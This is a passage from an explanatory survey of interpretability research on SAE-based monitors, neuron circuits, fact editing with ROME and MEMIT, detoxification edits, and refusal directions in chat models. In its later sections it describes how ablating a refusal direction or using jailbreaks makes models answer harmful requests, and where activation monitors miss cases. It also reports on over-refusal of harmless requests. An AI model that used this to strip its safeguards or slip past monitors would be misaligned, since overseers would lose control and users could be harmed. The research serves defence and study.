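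Because of absorption, a monitor that relies on one feature can miss cases in ways that are hard to notice. For example, a feature for threats might respond to most threats but miss one common kind that has its own feature.

Correlated concepts can merge for the same reason. Suppose anger and insults nearly always occur together in the training texts, with strengths 3 and 4 and directions at right angles. A single merged feature again has a penalty of 5 instead of 7. If that feature reads along the merged direction, a text that is angry but not insulting still activates it at 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, about a third of its usual strength. An insult alarm with a low threshold would wrongly flag that text.

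Makelov and colleagues found a related failure, which they call occlusion. One attention head represented both names in the sentence, and removing either representation changed the model's preference between the names by a similar amount. The SAEs learned clear features for many values of the non-repeated name but few of the repeated one, whose directions were only slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the longer directions in the activations, more features for the repeated name appeared. An occluded concept would therefore have no SAE feature to monitor, even though the model uses the concept.

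### What survives a change of dictionary

Researchers can separate the properties of a model from the artefacts of an SAE by changing the SAE and leaving the model alone. Jin and colleagues did this by adding an extra penalty to each feature, equal to the square root of the sum of its squared activations across a batch of texts. If a concept appears at strength 1 in two texts, the total penalty is √2, or about 1.41, when one feature covers both texts, and 2 when two features cover one text each. The extra penalty reduced both splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction. Since the language model was the same, much of the original splitting and absorption must have come from how the SAEs were trained.

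Other failures come from the model's own geometry. Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU feature can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary can separate all the examples from all the non-examples. A group of features that must all fire together can separate more concepts, because each feature can exclude different non-examples. But even a group fails if a non-example lies inside the smallest convex region around the examples, as the centre of a ring does. More training can't fix this, but an alarm that goes off when any one of several features fires could still separate the ring from its centre.

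Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested the simplest features, those that fire for one word and its variants. They compare these to grandmother cells. Such features are rare. Of the 294,912 features in a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, 364 met the criteria, and 91% of those were in the first layer. The researchers used a different method to identify features for the causal tests. They subtracted a feature's contribution wherever it was active and measured the model's raw score for the word, in 208 layers across seven pairings of a model with a set of SAEs. In 178 of those layers, the score fell significantly more than when they removed random features of similar strength.

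The model therefore uses these directions, but the effect of deleting one depends on the SAE. With LlamaScope, a family of SAEs for Llama models, 96–98% of the words stayed within twice their former rank among the model's candidates at the same layer, which suggests that other features made up for the loss. With GemmaScope, on two Gemma 2 models, only 62–71% did. That comparison changes the model as well as the SAE. A cleaner comparison used two SAE families for the same Gemma models and matched 627 features by word. Deleting features from one family disrupted later layers more than deleting their matches from the other. Changing only the SAE's activation function had the opposite effect, so Cho and colleagues suspect that other parts of the training recipe explain the difference.

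Even when a feature represents a single word, the claim that a model needs it depends partly on the SAE. Such a claim is harder to check for a feature labelled "deception", because the label can't be verified against a list of words.

High scores on standard evaluations do not resolve the question. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. The editing test of Makelov and colleagues distinguished trained SAEs from random ones more clearly. SAEs trained on the sentences about names did much better than SAEs with directions frozen at random, but SAEs trained on general web text did no better than the frozen ones. Edits using the web-text SAEs often had to change 32 or more features to have a clear effect. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs extensively and studied one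 small model, so newer SAEs may do better.

### Small sets of neurons

Some researchers have returned to studying neurons, which don't require a learned dictionary, while others train the network itself to be sparse. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the output of the MLP, where the nonlinear function no longer acts on each number separately. Circuits built from the values inside the MLP, just after that function, were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from its output.

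Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate each neuron's influence on that preference. On 40 new pairs, they left the most influential neurons unchanged and set the rest to their average activation. Leaving about 200 neurons unchanged preserved the preference almost completely, and setting only those 200 to their averages almost eliminated it. With a better method of estimating influence, circuits made of neurons did as well as circuits of the same size made of SAE features.

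This is strong evidence that a few neurons can carry a grammatical distinction, but the test is easier than it sounds. A neuron set to its average still carries whatever the sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons only have to carry the difference between singular and plural.

Arora and colleagues also used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced the answer "Austin" to 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the group for states in general did not alter its top answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron in layer 23 usually changed the top answer from the capital to the state. This neuron seems to control the step from a state to its capital, but the experiment did not test what else it does, so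 the neuron may carry other concepts too.

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, looked for small sets of neurons that can switch on a task, such as translating a word into French. Their method compares attention-head outputs at the last token with and without ten worked examples in the prompt, chooses a few neurons, and repeatedly adjusts which ones to change and by how much. Across 12 tasks and three models, changing 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of the total, raised average accuracy from 1–28% to 86–98%, though 4 to 32 neurons were often enough.

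The neurons' effects depended on one another. Changing some neurons alone lowered the score of the correct answer, even though a first estimate had predicted that they would help. The best strength for one neuron could also depend on another neuron in a different layer. Small sets of neurons did much better when spread over several layers than when confined to one, though a single layer could be enough for sets of 64 or more.

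These sets pass the test of addition, but many of their neurons are not specific to a concept. Ernst and colleagues steered a version of Gemma 2 towards 150 different concepts with 256 neurons each. 81 neurons each appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so on average they made up at least a quarter of a set. The rest did carry some meaning, since related concepts tended to have similar sets. Monitoring one of the 81 shared neurons would give little information about which concept was present.

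Neuron axes are less useful outside the MLPs and attention heads. The axes of the residual stream are in principle arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether training gives these axes meaning anyway. They ran 12 models on 627 sentences, matched each axis of one model to the most similar axis of another, and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. Then they rotated one model's axes at random and repeated the procedure.

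The correlation averaged 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 for the rotated ones, a small gap that appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also matched linguistic properties better, such as grammatical correctness and the pleasantness of a word. The advantage was close to zero before training and grew during training, so it is mostly learned. Because the comparison doesn't involve a dictionary, the advantage is a property of the models themselves.

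However, the best rotation the researchers found matched every target much better than the original axes did, so most of the relevant structure lies along directions spanning several axes. De Varda and colleagues also point out that an axis can carry more information than a random direction and still respond to several concepts. For a monitor on the residual stream, a fitted direction is still a better choice than a single axis.

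### A concept across many layers

Even with a good direction, an engineer has to choose a layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured how seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, develop through the layers of 35 models. At each layer ℓ, the measure compares texts with and without the concept:

S_ℓ = (distance between the two average activations) / √(average variance of the two groups)

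A high S means that the groups are far apart relative to their spread. S usually rose over a run of layers, and often fell and rose again, whereas it would jump at a single layer if the concept appeared only there. Henry counted an average of 2.20 such regions for each pairing of concept and model. The count depends on a permissive threshold, which accepts peaks as low as 0.5% of the highest value, and Henry's method assigns every layer to some region. But some of the peaks are large. In Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, S for the order of events in time peaked strongly at layers 4 and 12.

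The direction also changes between peaks. Across 34 cases with more than one peak, the average overlap between the early and late directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. Identical directions would score 1, and random ones about 0.02. A monitor that applied the late direction at the early peak would therefore pick up less than half of the difference between the two groups. Henry could not determine whether the model holds two separate representations or one that gradually turns. According to a companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), the direction may still be turning at the layer where the groups are furthest apart, which is where researchers usually fit their probes.

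In 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model, a direction taken from a later layer, just after a region, was more precise than one taken from the peak. A control at matched depths suggests that the benefit comes simply from being deeper in the network.

The best layer for an edit varies between models. In older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, a concept's direction persists through the later layers, and removing it worked about equally well at any of them. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models. Henry measured success by how far the two groups moved together, which may not match a change in what the model writes.

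### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts seem to occupy a curve or a surface instead of a line. One example is the disputed circle for the days of the week. De Varda and colleagues also cite work that places numbers on a helix, and Henry cites a study by Gurnee and colleagues that found curved structures for counting characters. An SAE can only describe such a shape with several straight directions, so it may split the concept even when trained perfectly. Such a split reflects the model's geometry, unlike the meaningless fragments of the position attribute.

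A concept that a model represents along a curve can be easy to monitor but hard to edit. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. A probe that points towards Wednesday scores 1 on Wednesday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday, and less than zero on the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Wednesday. But ablating that direction flattens the circle onto a line. This shrinks the distance between Thursday and Friday from 0.87 to 0.19, so the model may confuse those two days even though the edit was meant to affect only Wednesday.

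## Editing a fact or a toxic habit at one layer

The best-studied edits to a model's weights change a single fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) argued that a model recalls such a fact in the MLPs of its middle layers, and showed that changing one matrix in one of those MLPs can change the model's answer.

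### Tracing a fact

Their method, causal tracing, finds the place by running the model many times on the same prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Paris".

1. Run the model normally. Record the probability of "Paris" and every activation, one for each token at each layer.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower" before they enter the first layer. The model loses information about which building the prompt names, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
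3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the activation from step 1. Let the later layers continue from there.
4. Do this for every token and layer, and map how far each restored activation raises the probability of "Paris" above its level in step 2.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in this example), recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring activations in late layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

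The researchers then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention heads separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They also restored an early activation while holding the MLPs at that token in their noisy state. Restoring the early layers then lost its effect, so that effect must have depended on the MLPs.

Based on this, they proposed that the middle MLPs take in the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention heads later carry the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

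### The ROME edit

To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. An MLP first computes the values of its neurons, and then a second weight matrix, W, turns those values into the MLP's output. ROME treats W as a memory that returns a stored value v when it receives a key k, so that Wk ≈ v. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it replaces W with W′:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

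Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- **k** is the list of neuron values at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over a set of short random contexts.
- **v** is an output that makes the model answer "Rome". An optimiser searches for it, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a".
- **C** is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. It records which patterns of neuron values are common.

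Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the new matrix returns exactly the new value. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so its rows are all multiples of one another, which makes it a rank-one matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer.

The edit also changes the output for another subject's key q, by (v − Wk) times the fraction (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. Suppose an MLP has only two neurons, k = (1, 1), and C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the first neuron is usually twice as strong as the second. Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1). A subject with the key (1, 0) receives 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the change, and one with the key (0, 1) receives 80%. Without C, both would receive 50%, so C reduces the change to common patterns and increases the change to rare ones.

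Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from their CounterFact dataset. After nearly every edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% on rephrased prompts but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

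The edits work in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Tracing barely predicts where an edit works

On average over many facts, tracing and editing seemed to agree, as tracing pointed to the middle layers and edits also generalised best there, with a peak at layer 18. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. Many of these facts seemed to sit outside layers 4 to 9, the range edited by ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers and can edit many facts at once.

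If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at that layer. Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers and scored how far each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits did slightly worse on facts with a strong tracing effect there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The researchers then used regressions to measure how much of the variation in ROME's success each factor explains:

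| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer is known, the trace explains another 0.1 percentage points of the variation in ROME's score. That score averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% that the choice of layer explains probably reflects the failures at the last layer.

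This ceiling does not explain the whole result, because the pattern held for other measures of success and for other edits. Hase and colleagues tried four more goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and four editing methods. On average, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation in success, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most clearly in a task with little practical use, where the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses. Knowing where tracing located a fact barely helped in erasing it.

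Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model adds at others. On this view, tracing shows where activations carry a fact, but an edit's success depends on where changing the weights can alter the answer. Tracing did give useful coarser guidance about which token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens.

### What a successful edit proves

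Researchers also take a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had used probes to pick the 16 heads that best separated true from false answers, then steered those heads with difference-of-means directions. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, steering the 16 chosen heads worked far better than steering random sets of 16, which seemed to confirm the location.

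But the steering directions came from the same activations as the probes. At a head where a probe does poorly, the difference of means may be mostly noise, so steering there could fail because the direction is poor, even if the head is a good place to edit. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At the 16 chosen heads, this edit worked about as well as one trained without restriction to particular heads. At random sets of 16 heads, it often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the unrestricted edit, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

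So a successful edit shows that a location can influence the behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that location for it. To show that a location is special, researchers have to compare the best edit there with the best edits elsewhere. The experiment covers one behaviour in one small model, and the chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. It still refutes the general rule that a successful local edit reveals where a concept is.

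### Several routes to the same fact

Where a model appears to store a fact can also change with the wording of the prompt. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, searched for "knowledge neurons", the MLP neurons that most influence a given answer. They compared prompts for the same fact, such as "The capital of China is" and "China's capital is". For 77% of facts in Llama 3 8B, three search methods all identified largely different neurons for different wordings. The share was 42% in GPT-2, an older and smaller model.

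Low overlap could mean that the search methods are unreliable, so Chen and colleagues also erased the neurons. For the inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasing the neurons for one wording succeeded 34% of the time on that wording but only 4% of the time on the others. For the more consistent facts, the rates were 28% and 30%. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised success on other wordings of the inconsistent facts from 4% to 40%, but it also lowered the score for preserving unrelated answers from 0.90 to 0.50 and roughly doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Some facts therefore come close to having a fixed set of neurons, but an engineer can't assume that a given fact does.

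Whole layers can also be redundant. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest sets of layers that are enough to retrieve a fact. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the representation of "Angela Merkel" through only a few layers. At the layers in between, they substituted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need Merkel's activations at those layers.

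They ran this search on 2,000 facts in each of two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the shortest route they found used about six steps on average and ended near layer 5. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, it used about eight and ended near layer 8. A third of the routes in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When they let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a different route to the same answer for 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen.

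The activation at the end of a route was often not enough by itself to produce the right answer. When Hochman and colleagues kept only that activation from the main route and replaced all the earlier ones, Llama failed in 44.5% of cases.

The deeper routes appeared only under intervention, and Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use them in normal operation. But their search did not try every combination of layers, so it may have missed other routes. They suggest, as an explanation for Hase's result, that an edit can succeed by interfering with any step the answer depends on, even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

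### The old fact survives

Changing one matrix reliably makes a model answer "Rome", which is odd if the model has several ways to produce "Paris". Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that ROME and MEMIT edits override the old fact without deleting it. They trained a single mask, a list of weights to set to zero in the edited matrix, to undo as many of 3,000 different edits as possible, then tested it on 1,700 others.

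In GPT-2 XL, a mask that set 10% of the edited matrix to zero made the model prefer the original answer again after 82% of the ROME edits not used to train the mask. Without the mask, the model preferred the original answer after 0.2% of edits. Across three models and both editing methods, masks reversed 68–82% of unseen edits. The original answers must have survived the edits, because a mask only removes weights and could hardly have supplied answers to facts it was not trained on. The test facts involved the same ten kinds of relation as the training facts, so masks may work less well on other kinds.

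Holmov and colleagues also found that a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL makes the MLP's push towards the answer about 35 times stronger than usual. Attention heads in later layers then give this signal too much weight, and it overwhelms the original answer. Later MLPs behave much as they did before the edit. The mask removes the excess attention. Applying it during new ROME edits reduced their success rate from 98% to 38%, so most edits seem to depend on this mechanism. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, also found that attention in the middle and late layers promotes the new answer, but in their analysis attention and MLPs together suppress the old one.

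Redundancy and suppression help explain why edits often fail to change related facts. Suppose an engineer uses ROME to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then prompts it with "The most famous landmark in Paris is the". The prompt does not name the tower, so the edited MLP does not compute the tower's key and the edit has little effect. The prompt "The country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" does name the tower, but ROME chose the new value v only to make the model answer "Rome" when asked for the city. That value need not include "Italy", and the model may still reach "France" through layers the edit did not change.

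Holmov and colleagues argue that suppression is why changes do not spread to related facts. Their main experiments measure whether old answers return, not whether related answers change, so this part of the argument is an inference.

### Locating toxicity

ROME uses the last token of a fact's subject to find a key, but harmful text has no equivalent token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed DINM, a one-layer method that doesn't need one, in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*. DINM needs one harmful request with a safe and an unsafe response. It picks the layer where the activations for the two responses are furthest apart, called the toxic layer. It then trains the second MLP matrix in that layer to produce the safe response, with a penalty for changing the answer to an ordinary question. It also adds a short safety instruction to every prompt.

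The team tested DINM on SafeEdit, their own benchmark, which combines 540 harmful questions with 48 prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. On variations of the request used for the edit, including new questions and new attack prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 44% to 87% in LLaMA2-7B-Chat and from 47% to 97% in Mistral-7B. In a separate comparison that included the original request, editing a random layer instead of the chosen one lowered the average from 89% to 80% in LLaMA2 and from 97% to 68% in Mistral. The safety instruction without any edit achieved 65% and 72%.

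It is less clear that the edit removed toxicity. The team's own probe measured only a 2.72% drop in the toxicity of the edited weights. The edited models also refused some harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court, and tended to repeat themselves. Mistral's score on trivia questions fell from 51% to 48%. These side effects suggest that DINM worked partly by making the models refuse more readily. We would expect a large gap between safe and unsafe responses at any layer that helps determine whether the model refuses, so such a gap does not show that the layer stores harmful knowledge.

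In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to toxicity. They collected about 1,300 innocuous-looking prompts that led GPT-2 XL to write toxic text. They added noise to the phrase in each prompt that a classifier rated most toxic, rather than to the subject of a fact. Tracing pointed to the first six layers.

The researchers used MEMIT to replace the toxic continuations with a stock refusal. Editing several random layers cut the share of toxic outputs from 63% to 29%, while editing the traced layers cut it only to 53%. Perplexity rose from 78 to about 106 in both cases, but an automated judge rated the text from the traced edits as more coherent.

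Tracing was more useful for deletion, which lowers the probability of the toxic word without specifying a replacement. On 100 prompts, deleting at the traced layers left 22% of outputs toxic with a perplexity of 102, while deleting at random early layers left 19% toxic with a perplexity of 126. In this experiment, tracing helped limit the damage to the model's writing, but it did not identify the layers where deletion reduced toxicity most. Das and colleagues did not test whether the edits carried over to other prompts.

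### When harmless edits accumulate

Each edit also slightly affects other keys, and a deployed model may need thousands of corrections. In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made long series of harmless factual edits to models trained to refuse harmful requests, then counted how often the models gave unsafe answers to malicious questions.

Llama 3 8B Instruct gave unsafe answers to 12.3% of the questions both before editing and after 500 edits with AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect existing knowledge. The share rose to 21.0% after 2,000 edits, then fell to 17.9% after 2,500, possibly because the model was losing its general abilities. Qwen3-4B broke down altogether after 3,500 edits with the same method. None of these edits concerned safety, so testing only the edited facts and a few similar ones would have missed the rise in unsafe answers.

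Harmful edits act much faster. When 5% of 1,000 edits taught Llama to agree with malicious requests, the share of unsafe answers rose to between 26% and 45%, depending on the editing method.

The team's remedy, SAME, compares the model's activations under an instruction to answer malicious questions with its activations under an instruction to refuse them. It pushes each edit toward refusal and keeps the update away from patterns the model uses when it responds safely. Throughout the series of harmless edits, SAME produced a smaller share of unsafe answers than the other methods. With 5% harmful edits, it reduced the share in Llama but left it at 21%.

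### Where a local edit is enough

Local editing can still be useful for narrow changes. Suppose a company replaces its chief executive and wants its model to give the new name. The edit has to change one association, and the new answer should stay correct for some time. Users will mention the company by name, as ROME's key requires, and most will ask in ordinary ways, so the 96.4% success rate on rephrased prompts is the relevant evidence.

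An edit can also succeed without the engineer knowing where the model stores the old name, because Hase found that ROME works at almost any layer. The same finding undermines tracing as a guide to where to edit. A single edit still needs testing for side effects. Holmov and colleagues found that ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5, though Llama 3.2's rose only from 9.46 to 9.59.

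Suppression is also enough for this purpose. The old name may survive in the weights, and a mask might bring it back, but few people would go to that trouble for the name of a former chief executive. Suppression is less adequate for instructions for making a weapon, because someone may work hard to recover them.

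## Recognising and refusing harmful requests

When a chat model declines to help with a crime, it both represents the request as harmful and selects a refusal as its response. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so these two steps usually occur together. A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both.

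### Two signals at two points in the prompt

Models sometimes answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, and these mistakes help to distinguish recognising harm from refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such mistakes to argue that language models represent harm and refusal as separate concepts. Their online summary of the work compares activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat models place a few formatting tokens after each request. Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the first token, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the second. At the second token, a harmful request that the model would answer therefore looked like a harmless one.

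The researchers also steered models along the harmfulness and refusal directions. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two. The researchers therefore followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and had the model reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

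The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the one for the refusal direction. Models also use "No" to refuse, so a direction that merely triggered refusals should have made "No" more likely, but the harmfulness direction made it less likely. The refusal direction would make "No" more likely whether or not it changed the model's judgement, so the unchanged answer is weak evidence that the judgement stayed the same.

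A monitor needs to read the harmfulness signal, because one that read the refusal signal would mainly flag requests the model was about to refuse anyway and would miss harmful requests it was about to answer. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) weaken the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed its representation of harm.

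The team's own monitor, Latent Guard, checks whether a request's activation lies closer to the harmful group or the harmless one. On persuasion-based jailbreaks of the model Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to classify unsafe text. This is one of the most favourable comparisons for Latent Guard, which did about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better across jailbreak methods in general.

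If a model refuses too many harmless requests, an engineer wants it to refuse less often without treating dangerous requests as safe. The edit should therefore act on refusal and leave the representation of harm unchanged.

The harmfulness signal may be less reliable than these results suggest. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks work by suppressing both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model starts to answer, and proposes a form of fine-tuning that ties the two directions together. This is compatible with Zhao's finding, which covers only some jailbreaks, but a monitor has to work on the others too.

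### One refusal direction or several

The best-known claim about refusal is that it depends on one direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a direction in each tested chat model that largely governed whether the model refused. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions.

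Removing the refusal direction had little effect on most measures of general ability, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8. They also found a different direction that controlled refusal about as well, and removing it lowered the score only to 56.7. Some of the drop in truthfulness was therefore due to the choice of direction rather than to the loss of refusal itself.

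Wollschläger and colleagues also found families of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction formed by mixing a few basic directions in positive amounts. With two basic directions at right angles, for example, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones with up to five basic directions. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of basic directions grew, and this happened sooner in small models than in large ones. Large models have longer activations, which may leave room for more directions that control refusal.

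The basic directions of a cone are at right angles, but removing one can still weaken another in later layers. Suppose an activation scores 2 along one refusal direction and 1 along another at right angles to it, and the next layer adds the first score to the second. Normally, the second score rises to 3. If the first direction is removed before that layer, the second score stays at 1, a third of its normal value, even though the edit did not change it directly. Right angles rule out interference only at the layer where the edit is made, since later layers can use the score along one direction to change the score along another.

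Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers, and vice versa. They therefore used a stricter test of independence, under which removing either direction must leave the other's presence unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed, though each additional one had a weaker effect on refusal. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, as expected if they belong to different mechanisms.

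An optimiser can also find directions that force a behaviour through mechanisms the model does not normally use, as the study of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B illustrated. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this concern by showing that changes to the prompt text could weaken one of their independent directions. Ordinary inputs can therefore affect that direction in principle, but the experiment does not show how often they do.

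### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, although most of this work treats refusal as a response to danger. For example, a user may ask a text-only model to transcribe a recording, request a summary without providing the document, or ask about the model's childhood. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven categories of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concerned safety or content policy, including hate speech, crime and professional advice. Four covered requests that were incomplete, impossible to settle, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. The last came from a benchmark for over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

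The researchers found one direction for each category and measured the overlap between them. In Gemma, the overlap was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly the same (0.92), while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests were almost at right angles (−0.06). Sampling error can't explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category overlapped by about 0.95 or more.

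Topic alone does not explain the differences either, because each category covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all eleven. The researchers also rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities while keeping their topics. Steering with the resulting direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. But two other ways of rewriting safety prompts had no such effect, and three rewrites that went the other way raised safety-based refusals only from 26 to between 30 and 33. The directions therefore partly reflect the reason for refusing.

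Despite these differences, steering along any of the eleven directions had a similar effect on how often the models refused. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 92–100% of harmful requests and 93–100% of harmless ones across the eleven directions. Because the model refuses nearly everything at that strength, almost any direction would look alike, so the lower strengths are more informative. The table compares two directions with an overlap of only 0.42, one for hate speech and one for requests that treat the model as human.

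| Direction added to Gemma | Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 10 | 94% | 22% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Hate speech | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Treating the model as human | 10 | 95% | 24% |
| Treating the model as human | 30 | 95% | 38% |
| Treating the model as human | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Treating the model as human | 100 | 100% | 97% |

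The two directions behave differently at a strength of 30, but the hate-speech direction at 30 has nearly the same effect as the other direction at 60. Both follow roughly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but at different strengths. Joad and colleagues found this pattern more widely, with safety directions taking effect at lower strengths than directions for incomplete or unsupported requests.

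The choice of direction did change the reason the model gave for refusing. A separate language model sorted 25 of Gemma's refusals for each direction by reason. With the direction for treating the model as human, all 25 cited the model's limitations, even though the requests were harmful. With the directions for professional advice and inappropriate topics, all 25 cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for treating the model as human produced safety-based refusals about half the time.

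Removing directions had much less uniform effects than adding them. The researchers removed one category's direction at a time and tested the models on requests they normally refused, drawn from all eleven categories. In Gemma, removing the crime direction stopped 14% of refusals, and removing any of the other ten stopped at most 4%. The figures ranged from 14% to 39% in Llama and from 1% to 74% in Qwen. Removing a direction based on a mixture of categories stopped 35–46% of refusals on average, depending on the model, with wide variation between samples.

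The result also depended heavily on which prompts the researchers used. Removing directions based on two different selections of prompts from the same dataset stopped 2% and 76% of Gemma's refusals. It is therefore risky to conclude that refusal is distributed because one removal failed, or localized because one succeeded.

Another direction, derived from safety prompts, gives clearer evidence that refusal has several components. Gemma originally refused every request in the safety categories. With this direction removed, it refused at most 15% in each, but it still refused 34–45% of requests in the four categories unrelated to danger. A direction can therefore control most safety refusals but miss part of what makes the model decline other requests.

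### How a distributed representation can have one control

A simple model shows how eleven different directions can act like one dial. Suppose that each category's direction r_i combines a core c, which all categories share, with a part u_i of its own:

r_i = (c + u_i) / √2

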